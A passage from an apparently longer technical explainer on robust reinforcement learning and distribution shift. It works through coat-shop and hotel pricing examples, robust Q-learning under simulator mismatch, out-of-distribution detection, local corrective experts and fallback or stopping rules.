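|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $87 | $87 |
| 10 points | $100 | $81 | $87 |
| 20 points | $100 | $71 | $87 |
| 30 points | $80 | $66 | $75 |
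| 50 points | $60 | $49 | $59 |

With an allowance of 50 points, the shop gives up a third of the value it could have had. At 80 points, the worst case is no sales at any price, so all three prices tie at $0.

Abate and colleagues propose a way to choose between actions that have the same worst-case value. In their example, one action leads to a rewarding state with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is 0 and both actions have value 0, so an ordinary robust planner may pick either. But the second action is better for every other ξ. At ξ = 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.9, its value is 4.5, compared with 2.9 for the first.

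Abate and colleagues look for a policy that is optimal in the worst case and that no other policy *dominates*. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment in the set and better in at least one. They prove that an undominated, worst-case optimal policy always exists for s-rectangular sets, and their algorithm finds one with little extra computation.

The rule only breaks ties, so it wouldn't stop the shop from charging $60 in the last row of the table, and it wouldn't help at 80 points either. The example works because the same ξ determines both probabilities. If the chance of a sale can vary separately at each price, every price is best in some environment, so none dominates.

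### Robust Q-learning in a wrong simulator

Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, apply robust planning to an agent that practises in a simulator without knowing its probabilities. The designer specifies only how much the real probabilities may differ from the simulated ones. In terms of rewards, the learning target is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − γ c(s, a)

where c(s, a) is the largest fall in the average next-state value that the allowed errors could cause. If two possible next states are worth $50 and $100, and the errors can move 10 percentage points of probability from the better to the worse one, c is $5.

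The agent can't check whether such an error is possible. If the better state has only a 3% chance in the simulator, at most 3 percentage points can move, so the correct deduction is $1.50, but the algorithm still deducts $5. Roy and colleagues use β for the largest amount by which the allowed errors exceed the possible ones, summing the differences over all next states. Here, one state's chance is 7 points too low and the other's is 7 points too high, so β is 0.14.

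They prove that the algorithm converges if γ(1 + β) < 1. At γ = 0.9, β must be below about 0.11, so the example fails the condition. When the condition holds, the learned values differ from the correct robust values by a relative error of at most

γβ / (1 − γ(1 + β))

At γ = 0.9, this is 10% for β = 0.01 but 82% for β = 0.05. If β is zero, the algorithm finds the robust values exactly.

Roy and colleagues tested the method on small games and control tasks in OpenAI Gym, where they sometimes moved the agent to a random state after its action. The robust agents did better than ordinary ones, but the comparisons favoured them by using the best robust agent from a search over sizes of the uncertainty set. The robust agents' performance fell when the set was too large. Their scores also varied erratically with its size, which Roy and colleagues attribute to small samples.

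A robust policy also can't use evidence that the worst case hasn't happened. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning under model misspecification*, Yu, Wang and Zhang (2021) instead train an agent whose actions depend on its recent history. For example, an agent driving a vehicle can infer how heavy the load is from how the vehicle responded to its last few commands, and drive accordingly. During training, an adversary changes physical parameters such as mass within a set range.

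Yu, Wang and Zhang argue that this beats a robust policy because an agent that knows the parameters can act optimally for each setting. That is true, but an agent that has to infer them may lose reward while it learns. The method also assumes the parameters rarely change, and it prepares the agent only for the kinds of change the designer included.

### Testing the form of the model

Anyone who relies on a structural model can first test its assumptions. In 1984 the economists Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden proposed a test of the logit's independence of irrelevant alternatives. A hotel fits the model to all its bookings, then removes one room type and refits it to the guests who chose something else. If the assumption holds, both fits estimate the same coefficients, so the results should differ only by chance. For a single coefficient b, the test statistic is

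(b_subset − b_all)² / (variance_subset − variance_all)

Suppose the price coefficient is −0.010 in the full data, with a standard error of 0.001, and −0.014 in the subset, with a standard error of 0.002. The statistic is about 5.3. If the assumption were true, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the hotel should doubt the logit.

Shen and Jaillet recommend this test to hotels that want to use their choice-assisted learner. But the test concerns which room a guest books, so a hotel could pass it and still badly underestimate cancellations. The coat shop can't run the test because its customers can only buy or not buy, and removing either option leaves no choice to model.

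A more general check is to predict sales that the shop held out when it fitted the model. Holding out days at random tests the model only on the mix of prices in the log. If the log included some days at $100, the shop could instead hold out all of those days and fit the logit to the other two prices. With the bargain hunters among its customers, it could then discover that the logit is wrong at $100. But no split of the log can test the model at a price the log doesn't contain.

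### Comparing predictions with new sales

After deployment, the shop can keep checking the model's *calibration* by comparing predicted sales with actual ones. Suppose the shop charges $100 and its customers become twice as sensitive to price, so that the chance of a sale falls from 40% to 10%. After 25 customers, the model predicts ten sales and the shop has made two or three, a gap of about three standard deviations. Smaller errors take much longer to detect. If the chance falls only to 33%, the gap takes about 200 customers to reach two standard deviations, which is more than six months at one customer a day.

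Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A shop that tested each day's new data with a 5% false-alarm rate would get about 18 false alarms a year.

Calibration checks don't directly test predictions about actions that the current policy never takes. The airline that ended up protecting only 20 seats lost over a fifth of its revenue while its forecast was perfectly calibrated. Similarly, suppose the shop with the full warehouse charges $60, its best price while the bargain hunters are around. If they leave, 80% of customers still buy at $60, so the records show no change, even though charging $80 would now earn $1.60 more a day.

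To notice this, the shop has to try $80 from time to time. While the bargain hunters are still there, each test day costs it $16. About 20 test days are enough to distinguish a 62% chance of a sale from a 40% chance, so a round of tests that finds no change costs about $320. The shop would gain that much in 200 days by switching to $80 after the bargain hunters leave.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

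An *out-of-distribution detector* measures how far the current inputs are from the training data. It can raise an alarm before any rewards arrive, but it misses changes in how the environment responds to familiar inputs. For example, a customer viewing a $100 coat gives the detector the same input before and after customers become more sensitive to price.

Zhao built such a detector for the simulated walker whose torso became heavier. A network turns a few video frames into a list of numbers, and the detector measures how far these are from their usual values. Zhao set the alarm threshold so that 5% of ordinary clips would exceed it. The detector flagged over 95% of clips at every increased torso mass, including fourfold, sixfold and eightfold increases that Zhao hadn't used to set it up.

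The detector may be responding to how the walker moves rather than to the change in physics. In another test, Zhao used a simpler rule that compares each state with the average ordinary state and the average state after each known shift. When friction was lower or joint damping was doubled, the rule classified about 99% of states as ordinary, which was harmless because the agent still walked well and had little to correct. But with much weaker motors, the agent could barely walk, and the rule still classified 46% of states as ordinary.

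Detecting a shift also doesn't identify it. Zhao tried eight methods for separating known torso masses from new ones, and they did little better than chance.

### Adding local corrections

After an in-family shift triggers an alarm, refitting the model is enough if the shop sells at two or more prices and discards its old data. But refitting made the airline's decisions worse.

Zhao's paper, *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, tests another response, which leaves the model and the original controller unchanged. For each known shift, a small network called a *local expert* learns a correction, and the agent takes the action

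original action + correction

If the current state looks ordinary, the correction is zero.

To train an expert, Zhao collected runs in the changed environment and paired an action from a more successful part of a run with one from a less successful part. The expert learned corrections that moved the original action closer to the better one. The experts improved results consistently only when the two parts differed clearly in return.

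The table shows the results over 30 paired runs for each row. The walker has a separate expert for each change.

| Change to the walker | Original return | Effect of the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Torso mass tripled | 26 | +5.3 |
| Torso mass five times as large | 27 | +6.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 21 | +2.6 (p = 0.06) |
| Motor gear ratio cut to 0.3 | 65 | −17.1 (p = 0.07) |

Both torso-mass gains are statistically significant, and the experts still helped in a second set of runs. However, with a return of about 32 out of 1,000, the walker still can't walk properly. On a simulated cheetah, the method clearly helped when the torso was five times as heavy, but not when it was three times as heavy.

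The expert for weaker motors probably made performance worse, even though it learned to predict the preferred actions better than the torso-mass experts did. Zhao attributes this to the wide spread in the original controller's returns under this shift, from about 15 to about 90. The preferred action in a pair may have seemed better only by luck, in which case the expert learned from noise.

The simpler alternatives reduced performance under normal conditions. Retraining the whole controller on the shifted environment lowered it by 20 to 50 points, and adding one correction to every action lowered it by 410. Penalising uncertain plans didn't help, because identifying a risky plan doesn't give the agent an alternative.

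These results support the claim that adapting to a change is harder than detecting it, but only for large changes in torso mass. Such changes are easy to detect, and it is unclear how much of the lost performance any agent could have recovered.

### Fallbacks: some tested, some only recommended

A *fallback rule* specifies when the agent should stop relying on its usual method and what it should do instead. Zhao tested a rule that turns off the experts when a state looks ordinary. The rule reduced the loss in return caused by the torso-mass experts from 23 points to 8 when friction was low, and from 18 to 3 when damping was doubled. It didn't help when the torso mass was doubled, where the experts lowered the return by about 4 points with or without it. The rule protects only against unnecessary corrections, since the agent falls back on a controller that may itself be failing.

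An agent can also stop and hand over control. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) prove guarantees for an agent that imitates an expert. The agent has records of the expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only of the states in the new one. Many policies may fit the training records equally well. The agent follows one of them while a small group of the others would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. For example, a car trained on dry roads should pull over in a blizzard if policies that agreed on every dry road disagree about how to turn.

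With high probability, the agent rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new environment it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. But with 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, Goel and colleagues' simplest bound needs about a million recorded runs from each environment to keep both the stopping rate and the loss (as a share of the largest possible cost) at or below 10%.

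The basic guarantee assumes that the expert's policy is the same in both environments, so it doesn't cover a shop whose best price changes in a familiar situation. A shop would also need records of an expert pricing coats for the new customers, and it can't simply stop setting prices.

Shen and Jaillet recommend that hotels give the choice model less weight, or switch to the model-free learner that waits for real outcomes, if the predicted and observed choice probabilities differ by more than a threshold. They don't say how to set the threshold, and none of the experiments they list tests this rule. The closest is their "doubly robust" variant, which switches to real outcomes whenever they arrive, whether or not a threshold has been crossed. Its results were mixed. They also recommend, but don't test, having managers review large price changes and introducing the system gradually alongside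 a control group.

Switching learners should slow learning only slightly, because real outcomes arrive within 14 days. But the agent's Q-values would still reflect the model's errors, and so would its replay memory, which holds at least 10,000 decisions, or more than 27 years of records at one price a day. Before the new learner could correct the old mistakes, the hotel would have to replace the model's estimates with real outcomes or delete the records that contain them.
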